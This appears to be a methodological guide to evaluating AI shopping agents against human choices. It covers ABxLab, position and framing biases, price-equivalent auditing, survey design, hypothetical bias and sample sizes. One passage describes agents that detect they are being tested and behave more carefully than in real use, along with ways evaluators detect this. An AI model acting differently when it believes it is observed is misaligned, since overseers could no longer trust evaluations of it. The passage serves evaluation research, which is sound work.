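| Stakes | Only one side bears the cost of a bad choice | Choices without consequences may be careless or idealised | Make some of the human choices real |
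| Instructions | One side buys "the best", the other what it likes | Choices shift towards whatever the wording stresses | Give both the same wording, in several versions |
| Belief that the choice is real | One side suspects a test | Behaviour looks better than it would be in use | Search the agent's reasoning for suspicion; vary the giveaways |

### ABxLab: 17 agents and 30 people

ABxLab, the test system in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, is a good case to audit because it compares agents with people on the same products. It intercepts each page of a website and edits it before the agent reads it, so researchers can change a price or add a sales message without building their own shop.

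The researchers took 50 pairs of similar products from a simulated shop. They wrote ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and attached each one to the first product, the second product or neither. This gave 1,500 trials for each of 17 models, and further experiments brought the total to over 80,000. Thirty people made 50 choices each, enough to cover each trial once.

The table gives the effects in percentage points. Because the chooser must pick one of the two products, an effect is the difference between their chances of being chosen. People's price effect of 9.4 points means that, other things equal, they chose the cheaper product about 55% of the time.

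| Feature | People | Agents, same trials | Agents with a larger effect than people (ignoring direction) | Largest agent effect in any of the main trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | −35.4 to 88.8 | 13 of 17 | 92.7 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 2.9 to 81.2 | 16 of 17 | 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | −0.9 to 34.3 | 14 of 17 | 93.2 |
| Sales message | 9.9 | −4.0 to 37.2 | 8 of 17 | 62.1 |

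The paper contrasts the human effects with agent effects of more than 90 points, but some of that difference comes from comparing different trials. The 93.2-point effect is Llama 4 Maverick's response to price in trials where both products had the same rating. People never faced those trials, and they might also have paid more attention to price when the ratings were equal. In the trials that both people and agents faced, Llama 4 Maverick's price effect was 30.2 points. Averaged over the four features in those trials, the effects were about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the agents. The agents were therefore roughly two to four times as sensitive overall, but nine of the 17 responded less to sales messages than people did.

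The human figures are also uncertain, since only the effect of sales messages was statistically significant. Averages, like market shares, can hide consistent individual preferences. If 55% of people always bought the cheaper product and 45% always bought the more expensive one, the average price effect would be only 10 points. With 50 choices per person, an evaluator could estimate the price effect for each person with a standard error of about 14 points, which is easily precise enough to detect such people.

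### Options the agent misreads

In ABxLab, people and the agent chose from the same pairs of options, but they face the same decision only if the agent reads the options correctly. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an agent that may misread its menu. Given a menu S, the agent forms an interpretation, I(S), and picks its favourite option from it. The interpretation can omit available products or include unavailable ones.

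Suppose Maya and her agent both prefer the over-ear headphones to the earbuds, and the earbuds to the wired pair, but the agent has mixed up the listings. It mistakes the over-ear listing for the earbuds, the earbuds listing for the wired pair, and the wired listing for the over-ear pair.

| Menu | What the agent thinks is on it | Agent picks | Maya picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-ear, earbuds | Earbuds, wired | Earbuds | Over-ear |
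| Earbuds, wired | Wired, over-ear | Over-ear, which is not on the menu | Earbuds |
| Over-ear, wired | Earbuds, over-ear | Over-ear | Over-ear |
| All three | All three | Over-ear | Over-ear |

The match rate is only 50%, although the preferences are identical. Menus with a single product expose the mix-up, because an agent offered only the over-ear pair will try to buy the earbuds. Kops and Tsakas prove that when the misreading is a consistent relabelling like this one, both the misreading and the agent's preferences can be worked out from the agent's choices on menus of one and two products.

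Misreadings are harder to correct for when they are less regular. The model's basic assumption is that whatever the agent considers in a small menu, it still considers when the menu grows. Under this assumption, if the agent picks the earbuds from a small menu and the over-ear pair from a larger one that includes the small one, it must prefer the over-ear pair. Its preferences between other products may remain unknown. But if the agent always picks something and overlooks other products without any pattern, the evaluator can't learn anything about its preferences from its choices, since any choice could be the best of the products it noticed. The evaluator needs records of which pages the agent opened. ABxLab keeps these records, and its agents generally looked at both products before deciding.

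### Information and its format

An ABxLab agent received the text and structure of the visible part of a page, but no images. In the matched trials, when the researchers removed differences in rating, most agents relied much more on price. Removing photographs could similarly make agents look more sensitive to price and ratings than they would be if they could see what people see. Missing images can also make agents look less sensitive to sales pressure. If the countdown banner above Maya's wired headphones is an image, an agent that reads only text won't see it and will seem unaffected by it.

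Giving agents screenshots doesn't guarantee that they face the same decision as people, either. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) found that web agents are drawn to large, high-contrast items near the top of a page, as people are, but that they rely heavily on the text in a product's card when deciding what to click.

The same facts can lead to different choices when they are presented in a different format. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave language models risky options either as stated odds or as a history of past outcomes, and the models' choices differed systematically between the two formats. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were less affected than conversational ones. An evaluator makes the same kind of change by giving people a star rating and the agent a list of individual reviews.

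Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, rebuilt the online grocery shop from an earlier experiment on people and had 3,600 agents each choose one product from each of six categories. People and agents faced more similar environments than in ABxLab, although the human choices come from a different study several years earlier.

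### Permitted actions

People in ABxLab picked one of two products. The agents could take nine kinds of action, including scrolling, typing, switching tabs and going back, and a trial ended when they put something in the cart or had taken ten actions. Neither the people nor the agents could sensibly decline to buy, so the result doesn't show what either would do in a shop, where a person can leave without buying anything.

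The available actions can greatly affect the result. For *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of scenarios that differed in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy allowed an upload. They measured how much that fact changed a model's response in three settings: giving a verdict on a proposed action, accepting the action or stopping, and freely choosing what to do next. For Qwen3.8-27B, the effect was 73.2 points in the first setting, 68.0 in the second and 42.0 in the third. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 58.8, 36.1 and 1.7.

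In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the framing of the question separately from the number of available actions. Framing the question as a checkpoint decision raised the measured effect in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Adding more actions had effects that varied in size and direction, so no single correction converts a forced choice into a free one. If people answer "A or B?" while an agent is free to browse a website, the evaluator has to test both people and the agent in both settings.

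### Order, and the price of a sales message

ABxLab randomised the order of the products, which stops position from distorting the effects of price and rating. But its measure of order probably means different things for people and agents. In the published example, the agent starts in the second of two browser tabs, so the analysis treats the right-hand product as the one "viewed first". A person looking at two products side by side may well look at the left one first.

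Randomising also does not remove an agent's own bias towards a position, as Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found when they developed price-equivalent auditing. The method starts with two products matched on price, rating and specifications. One of them gets a sales message, and the researchers then raise its price step by step until the agent chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the message's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the message when it costs g per cent more, then

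price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. Price-equivalents distinguish messages that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product at least 95% of the time under six conditions, but the price-equivalents of those conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can also rank messages differently. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%. Telling the agent that nine in ten buyers keep the product, rather than that one in ten returns it, had a price-equivalent of 22.3%, although it won just 72% of choices at equal prices.

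Buecheler and colleagues did not have people do the same task. Testing people with the price increases too would put them and the agent on one scale, but a price-equivalent depends on both the message and how much the chooser cares about price. In a simple model, it is the message's influence divided by the chooser's sensitivity to price. If the message influences a person and an agent equally but the agent is half as sensitive to price, the agent's price-equivalent will be twice as large. The evaluator therefore also has to measure price sensitivity without any message.

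GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the messages were weak. Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%. To keep this position bias out of their estimates, the researchers put the product with the message first in exactly half of the trials. But with this balancing, an agent that always buys the first product will choose each product half the time at any price, just like a shopper who has no preference between them. If people are evenly split between the two products, this agent will match them perfectly without having considered either product.

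The remedy is to report results for each position separately. The stock warning was worth 6.1% when its product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The overall figure of 1.6% is the point where the average of the two curves crosses one half, so it is not the average of the two percentages. Being first was itself worth at most 3.2% on models that were highly sensitive to price, 14.0% on GPT-4o mini and over 80% on two models that were largely insensitive to price.

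*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) points out that when an agent works from an image of a shelf, the usual numbered labels follow the shelf's layout, so a preference for low numbers looks the same as a preference for one side of the shelf. Evaluators can separate the two preferences by shuffling the labels.

Telling the agent to ignore position reduces position effects but doesn't eliminate them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), this instruction cut the estimated advantage of the top row in a product grid by about a third and halved the disadvantage of the second column.

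### Time, memory and stakes

ABxLab's agents looked at one tab at a time and kept notes, with instructions to record everything they would need if they never saw the page again. In the published example, the agent wrote down one of the ten experimental messages, which said that a pair of headphones could not be returned. A message may carry more weight for an agent that copies it into its notes than for a person who skims past it. Evaluators could check this by putting both products on one page for the agent, or by showing people one product at a time.

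In Kang and colleagues' experiment, seeing the question in advance raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points when they had unlimited time to look, but by only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds. The effect of one feature of the environment can therefore depend on another, so testing features one at a time may miss part of their effect.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of time to decide is how much reasoning it does before acting. Halimeh and colleagues tested six models with no reasoning and with a lot of it. More reasoning made agents less likely on average to accept a preselected product, but more likely to follow information about what other shoppers chose. The first change occurred mostly in the largest models and the second mostly in the smaller ones. No single setting corresponds to a person taking their time, so an evaluator should try several and report the results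 for each.

Stakes are harder to equalise because an agent has nothing to spend or lose. Some studies therefore test whether merely mentioning money affects the agent's behaviour. *Artificial Effort* (2026) crosses an offer of pay for each correct answer with a request to behave like a human, and compares the results with those from a neutral prompt. A shopping test could vary whether the agent is told that the user's card will be charged. But because the stakes that matter are the user's, a study in which people choose between imaginary headphones while the agent buys real ones should make the people's choices real too.

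### Instructions and belief that the choice is real

ABxLab told its agents to add "the best product from the open tabs" to the cart. Someone told to find the best product will probably look at ratings, whereas someone choosing for herself may pick the color she likes. The wording may therefore explain some of the agents' sensitivity to ratings, which reached 81 points. Other results from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* make this plausible. When the prompt added that the user was on a tight budget, price largely displaced other factors in the agents' choices. When it said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of sales messages nearly disappeared.

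Even rewording the task without changing its meaning moved some of Buecheler and colleagues' price-equivalents by up to eight points. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked models how much money would compensate a user for an inconvenience, switching the prompt out of English changed the results by far the most. Any preparation given before the task also counts as instruction. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a grammar study in which people did better than language models, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received no examples.

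Finally, an agent may work out that it is in a test. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that treated their environment as simulated mostly did so because the clock advanced only when they used a tool. If an agent then behaves more carefully than it would in a real shop, the comparison will make it look better than it should. People in online studies also know that they are being studied, but this may affect them quite differently, so the two effects can't be assumed to cancel out.

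Asking the agent whether it thinks it is being evaluated is a poor test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a line asking models to state whether they were being evaluated or were in real use. In seven of ten runs, GPT-5.2 answered that it was being evaluated, but the transcripts showed that models took the question itself as a sign of an evaluation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) avoids this by having another language model search transcripts for unprompted suspicion, but this finds only suspicions that the agent writes down. A stronger test is to remove the signs of an evaluation from a random half of the trials and see whether the agent's choices change.

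### When equal conditions are the wrong aim

Testing a person and an agent under the same conditions helps to show whether the agent has its user's preferences, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do for that user. In use, Maya's agent might read 200 reviews before buying, while Maya would glance at the photographs and the first few comments. A test that limited the agent to what Maya could read in five minutes, or made Maya read web code, wouldn't reflect how either of them normally shops.

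*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* borrows the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from animal research. Such a comparison aims to make the incidental demands of a task similar for people and models, which may require giving each the task in a different format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing an ability because a model does not show it in a recognisably human way, and against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

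Equipment can also limit how well people perform. On one question about a small detail in a large image, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, compared with at most two of five people in any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to see such details on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the score as limited by the display.

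The conditions under which people should choose depend on the human reference. If the reference is the user's own choice, she should choose as she usually does, distractions included. If it is the competent choice, people need enough time and information to choose well, even if few shoppers take that much trouble. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* argues for testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools. For a shopping agent, matching those tools could mean giving people a good price-comparison site.

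An evaluator can separate the effect of the environment from the effect of who is choosing by testing both people and the agent in both environments. Suppose people choose the cheaper product 55% of the time in an ordinary online shop and 65% of the time from the agent's plain text, while the agent chooses it 85% of the time from the text. Judging by the change in people's choices, the environment accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap between people in the shop and the agent reading text, and the chooser accounts for the other 20. But if the agent chooses the cheaper product only 65% of the time in the shop, the environment changes its choices by 20 points. There is then no single correct way to divide the gap, because the text affects people and the agent differently.

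### Agents that meet different problems

A more capable agent can also reach products that its user would never have found. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the options available to an agent its reach, and argues that greater reach changes which decisions the agent faces.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob can each open boxes with uncertain payoffs. They have the same beliefs and preferences, and both open a box unless they expect to lose by it. Both can open three boxes, with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can also open two others, with expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5. He and Alice make the same decisions on the shared boxes, but Alice's expected payoff averages 0.67 per available box and Bob's averages 1.9, because the boxes that only he can open are better.

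Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare Alice and Bob on the problems each would actually meet. Their score is the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. Alice should delegate if

Bob's score on the problems he would meet ≤ Alice's score on the problems she would meet

Here Bob scores −1.57 and Alice −0.11, so Alice should delegate, even if Bob charges a small fee or has somewhat different preferences. Searching more widely can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that searches 50 shops may find a better price than Maya would, but it may also encounter more counterfeits, more unreliable sellers, and pages that sellers have adapted to influence agents.

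For an evaluator, this means that a high match rate on menus people normally see may not carry over to the menus an agent finds. Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers match road conditions for a similar reason. The remedy is to record a sample of the agent's menus and have people choose from them. The difference in average results then splits into two parts:

(agent − people, both on the agent's menus) + (people on the agent's menus − people on their own menus)

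In the example with the boxes, the first part is zero and the second is 1.23. Only the first part bears on whether the agent chooses as its user would. The second measures the benefit or harm of sending the agent to shop in places where the user would not have gone.

### What to disclose about the human test

Readers can check that people and the agent faced the same decision only if the report describes the conditions for both. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

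*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers describe how the human test differed from the AI test and how they elicited people's performance. If there was no human baseline, it recommends explaining why and offering another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. Every report included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all the reports.

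Those standards were written for tests of skill. A comparison of choices should also disclose:

- how the researchers selected the menus, and whether people or the agent would normally meet them
- screenshots of what people saw, alongside the exact text or images the agent received
- the full instructions to both, including examples and practice rounds
- whether either side could decline, keep searching or ask a question, and how the researchers counted unfinished trials
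- the order of the options, with results for each position
- people's time limits and typical response times, and the agent's reasoning setting and step limit
- what people were paid, and whether any choice was real
- the number of choices per person and how much individuals differed
- any sign that the agent suspected a test
- the model version and the dates of both tests.

The dates matter because an agent can change while its human baseline stays the same. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the estimated advantage of the top row rose from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in September, under the same default instructions.

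## Collecting human choices by survey and by paid experiment

Once people and the agent face the same decision, the evaluator has to choose whom to ask, how to word the question and whether the answers will have consequences. These choices all depend on the human reference.

| Human reference | Whom to sample | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| User's own choice | The user, more than once | "Which of these would you buy?", on the page as she normally sees it |
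| Average choice | A random sample of likely buyers | The same question |
| Delegated choice | The user, or a random sample of people who might use the agent | "Which of these should the agent buy for you?", with "none" and "ask me first" as possible answers |
| Competent choice | People who know the product and have read a description of the user's needs | "Which of these would suit this shopper?" |

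### What people would do and what they want done for them

People often want an agent to act differently from how they act themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated route. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers disguised the recordings and did not tell the students that one style was their own.

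On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, but they didn't realise it. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. If the researchers had only asked the students whether the car should drive like them, most would probably have said yes, and then liked that car less than a more cautious one.

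Fifteen people is a small sample, and the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people in which most also wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. They had described how they drove, so they seem to have known they were asking for something different.

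People's preferences also depend on how much the agent will do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. A questionnaire identified which option each person's values favoured, and the person then saw advice from three AI advisors. The first recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option.

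When choosing whom to ask for advice, 40% of the time people picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended against the option they favoured, more often than either of the others. For new tasks, their preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that advisor to the one that matched both their values and their favoured option. The share who wanted no advisor was 12% when the task was to give advice and 38% when it was to act for them. The new tasks were hypothetical, and the "favoured" option came from the questionnaire, so it may not be what the person would have done. Still, surveying people only about whose advice they like, or leaving out "none" as an answer, will overstate how many want an agent to act for them.

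The way people give instructions also affects their choices. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. But in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, people who delegated were more likely to contribute to a public good. An evaluator correcting for delegation therefore can't assume that it always shifts choices in the same direction.

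A survey about Maya's agent should have separate questions about what the agent may do and who makes the final decision, since respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* distinguished between the two. To measure the effect of wording, the evaluator can ask a random half of the sample what they would buy and the other half what the agent should buy for them. Someone who answers both questions in a row may repeat their first answer just to be consistent.

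### Four formats

Researchers can ask people directly which product they would buy, or the most they would pay for a product. This is quick, but it doesn't show which features led to the answer.

A vignette is a short prose description of a situation in which the researcher varies some details. For example, half of the respondents might read that Maya's headphones can be returned and half that they cannot. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of that detail.

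In a conjoint task, people choose between products laid out in a table, and the researcher randomises every attribute. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the typical version, in which each person makes one or more forced choices between two or more products. Suppose the products are headphones that vary in price, battery life, style and noise cancelling. Because the levels are random, headphones with and without noise cancelling are, on average, the same in every other attribute. If people choose 58% of the headphones that have it and 42% of those that don't, noise cancelling raises the share chosen by 16 percentage points. If raising the price from $100 to $140 lowers the share chosen by 20 points, each point is worth $2, and noise cancelling is worth about $32.

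Adding "none of these" to the menu makes it possible to estimate the most a person would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, give the usual rule: it is the highest price at which the product's utility is still at least that of buying nothing. If the features of a pair of headphones are worth 3 units of utility, buying nothing is worth 0, and each $10 on the price takes away 0.25, that price is $120. (Utility here is on an additive scale. The Luce rule's positive numbers are exponentials of it.)

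Conjoint surveys usually have eight to 16 tasks. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) used 12, each with three options and seven attributes, to limit mental effort while still revealing trade-offs. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that repeating the task requires assuming that people's preferences stay stable, that earlier tasks don't affect later ones, and that the order of the profiles doesn't matter. The evaluator can test the last assumption by randomising the order, as with the agent.

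The remaining format is a choice with real payment. An evaluator could give Maya $150, offer her the three pairs of headphones, and let her keep whatever she doesn't spend. To limit the cost, researchers often ask for many choices and carry out one at random. Since people don't know which choice will count, they have reason to take each one seriously. The evaluator can also pay only some of the participants. Paying all 369 people $150 each would cost about $55,000, while paying one in 20 would cost about $2,800. However, a smaller chance of payment may make people less careful.

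To find the most that someone would really pay, researchers can use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. Suppose the earbuds are worth $70 to Maya. She names a price, and a computer draws one at random. If the computer's price is no higher than hers, she buys the earbuds at the computer's price. Otherwise, she can't buy them. If she said $90 and the computer drew $80, she would have to pay $80 for something worth $70 to her. If she said $50 and it drew $60, she would miss a bargain. She therefore does best by naming $70.

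Research on people and AI often does not involve payment. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decision-making and found that 36 mentioned using or varying incentives for a particular purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies of consumer products and services, and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. In 16 of the comparisons, however, people paid more than they had said they would.

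In the meta-analysis, direct questions were more accurate than indirect methods such as conjoint analysis, though marketing textbooks often recommend conjoint analysis over direct questions because they consider it more like shopping. For everyday goods, the fitted model predicts an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect methods. For specialty goods, which people make a special effort to find, the figures are 28% and 40%. However, only 30 of the 115 comparisons used indirect methods, and the studies differed in other ways too. A direct question about price also can't replace a conjoint task when the evaluator wants to know how people trade battery life against noise cancelling.

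Other reviews report much larger biases:

| Review | Evidence | Hypothetical value compared with actual |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons, consumer products and services | 1.21 times (average) |
| Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* | 83 observations from 28 studies | 1.35 times (median) |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | 3.2 times (average) |

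Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviews summarise their data. Murphy and colleagues found that a few studies had very large biases, which raise an ordinary average much more than a median. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 10 have a median of 1.35 but an average of 3.05. Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded two outliers and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which also reduces the influence of extreme values. The reviews also cover different goods. Murphy and colleagues mostly covered public goods, such as environmental protection, which people rarely buy and may find hard to price.

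This bias can reverse the evaluation of a shopping agent. Maya would pay $30 for ten extra hours of battery life. If she overstates this by 21%, the survey estimate will be about $36. When the longer-lasting headphones cost $33 more, that estimate implies that she would buy them, but with her own money she wouldn't. The evaluation would then count an agent's overspending as a match and its correct decision not to buy as a mismatch.

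Because the bias varies so much between products and methods, it is better to make the choices real for a random part of the sample and compare the answers than to divide every survey answer by 1.21. The paid answers also depend on the procedure. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, the measured bias was about 20% larger when researchers ran practice rounds before the real purchase. Practice may have changed how much people were willing to pay in the real rounds, so it isn't clear which version is closer to what they would pay in a shop.

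### Surveys checked against real decisions

A survey can get the amounts wrong and still show correctly which features matter. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) is the standard test of this. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to decide on invented applicants, varying in seven attributes such as country of origin, education and years in Switzerland. Each respondent made ten decisions in one of five survey formats.

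The table shows, in percentage points, how far the estimated effects of the attributes were from their effects in the real votes. The last column gives the share of respondents who accepted every applicant they saw, which the forced-choice formats did not allow.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in prose | 3 | 15 | 63% |
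| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | – |
| One applicant in prose | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | – |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey format reproduced this gap almost exactly. The format that described a single applicant in prose looked most like the real leaflets, but the effect of origin in that format was too small to detect. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents paid less attention when they had no other applicant for comparison. Respondents who accept everyone reveal nothing about which attributes matter, so the more of them there are, the smaller all the estimated effects become. A survey that looks like the real decision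 can therefore still give poor estimates if respondents don't think about their answers.

The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. Even the best format predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, when 37% were. Similarly, a survey of shoppers might correctly show that they care more about price than the agent does, but misestimate how often they would leave without buying.

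A more recent test had the opposite result. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to complete a survey about almost identical applicants. Each of the 480 who completed it assessed eight applicants, then saw all eight on one page and decided whom to invite.

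The overall invitation rates were similar, at 54% for the real vacancies and 59% in the survey, but the applicants' attributes had different effects. A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by seven percentage points and made no significant difference in the survey. Employers might have hidden discrimination because it is illegal, but the survey results also differed for a less sensitive attribute, having dropped out of university. This lowered the chance of an invitation by five points in the survey and made no significant difference to real invitations (+2.8 points). Keeping only the respondents who took longest, or who seemed least concerned with making a good impression, did not bring the survey closer to the real invitations. Comparing only the employers who had taken part in both also gave much the same results.

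The Swiss survey may have worked where the German one failed because a vote has little consequence for the voter whichever way it goes, while an interview takes up an employer's time. The sensitivity of the topic doesn't explain the difference, since the main effect in both was discrimination by origin. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may predict low-stakes decisions better, and *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* makes a similar theoretical argument about low-risk situations. If they are right, surveys should work better for a $60 pair of headphones than for a car. This is a guess, because there are only two studies and their settings are so different. An evaluator who can observe even a few hundred real purchases should use them to check the survey.

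Paid experiments need checking too, because people may choose differently in a laboratory than in a shop, even when the money is real. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) found that people who were willing to pay more for lotteries in the experiment were more likely to say that they had overspent on loot boxes, the random prizes sold in video games. This is some evidence that the experiment reflects behavior outside it, but it relies on people's own accounts of their spending rather than on records.

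### Ellis and Huang: showing the agent or telling it

Ellis and Huang tied payments to people's own choices and to the choices that an agent made for them. Their 267 subjects first saw 13 pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payment, five were hard, and six tested for preference reversals like the earlier example with $30 and $40.

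The subjects could look back at these choices while they wrote their prompts. They also decided whether an agent acting for them should receive the prompt or the record of their choices. They then chose for themselves from 13 new pairs similar to the first set. They did not know that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make them match their prompts.

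Subjects received $5 plus the outcome of one lottery from the second set. Either they or an agent acting for them had picked that lottery, so a careless prompt could cost them money. An evaluator could use the same design for shopping by sending people either the headphones they chose or the ones their agent chose.

These are the shares of the new choices that Claude Opus 4.5 predicted correctly with different information, along with the result for a standard economic model of attitudes to risk:

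| Information about the subject | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, economic model | 75% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. An AI that knew nothing about the subject was still right 65% of the time, because people's choices between lotteries are often alike. The prompt therefore added six points and the choices nine. An evaluator who reported only that an agent matched its user 71% of the time would be crediting it for many choices it could have guessed without knowing anything about the user.

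The choices did better mainly because people's prompts left things out. Claude had the same information as the subjects when it wrote its own prompts, and these worked about as well as the choices. So the preferences could be put into words, but the subjects didn't manage it. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude more often wrote about expected value. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the study with GPT-5.4, its prompts led to 71% correct predictions, no better than the subjects' prompts. When GPT-5.4 used Claude's prompts, it got 74%.

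Subjects with the most preference reversals gained the most from showing their choices. For subjects with no reversals, the prompt and the choices did not differ significantly in accuracy. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of the prompt by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people with more reversals have more parts and so take more words to describe.

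Two choices were enough to match the prompt, but only if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for reversals. Easy choices didn't help enough because nearly everyone makes the same ones. An evaluator who can ask only a few questions would learn more about Maya by offering her earbuds and over-ear headphones at similar prices than by offering her identical headphones at different prices.

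The subjects were poor judges of which agent understood them better. Among the roughly 195 people for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% chose the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about seven points, so they may have had a slight ability to tell. Most of them (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A user's opinion of how well an agent understands her is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its match rate.

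People's words and choices can also conflict. The agent given only the prompt and the agent given only the choices made different predictions about a quarter of the time. When given both in these cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two shopping agents with the same instructions and purchase history could therefore buy different things for the same person.

How much of this applies to shopping is uncertain. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistent people were in their supermarket purchases and in risky choices in an experiment, and found no correlation. Someone whose lottery choices are easy to predict may therefore be hard to predict in a shop.

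### How many answers are enough

Suppose an evaluator expects that about 60% of people would choose the over-ear headphones and wants to estimate this share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of independent answers needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected share and e is the margin of error. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369. If the evaluator has no idea what the share will be, it is safest to assume 50%, which requires 385. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, or about 1,476. To estimate the share separately for people over and under 40, the evaluator needs 369 of each.

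The formula also assumes that the number of answers is fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks the results as they come in and stops when they look convincing will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* develops methods for conjoint surveys that allow this kind of checking.

It is tempting to save money by asking 37 people ten questions each, which gives 370 answers. But repeated answers from one person are not independent. If someone chooses over-ear headphones once, they are more likely than other people to do so again, so their second answer adds less information than a new person's would. The usual correction is

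effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 370 answers are worth 370 / 3.7 = 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly ten points instead of five. If everyone always gives the same answer, ρ is 1, and the 370 answers are worth only 37.

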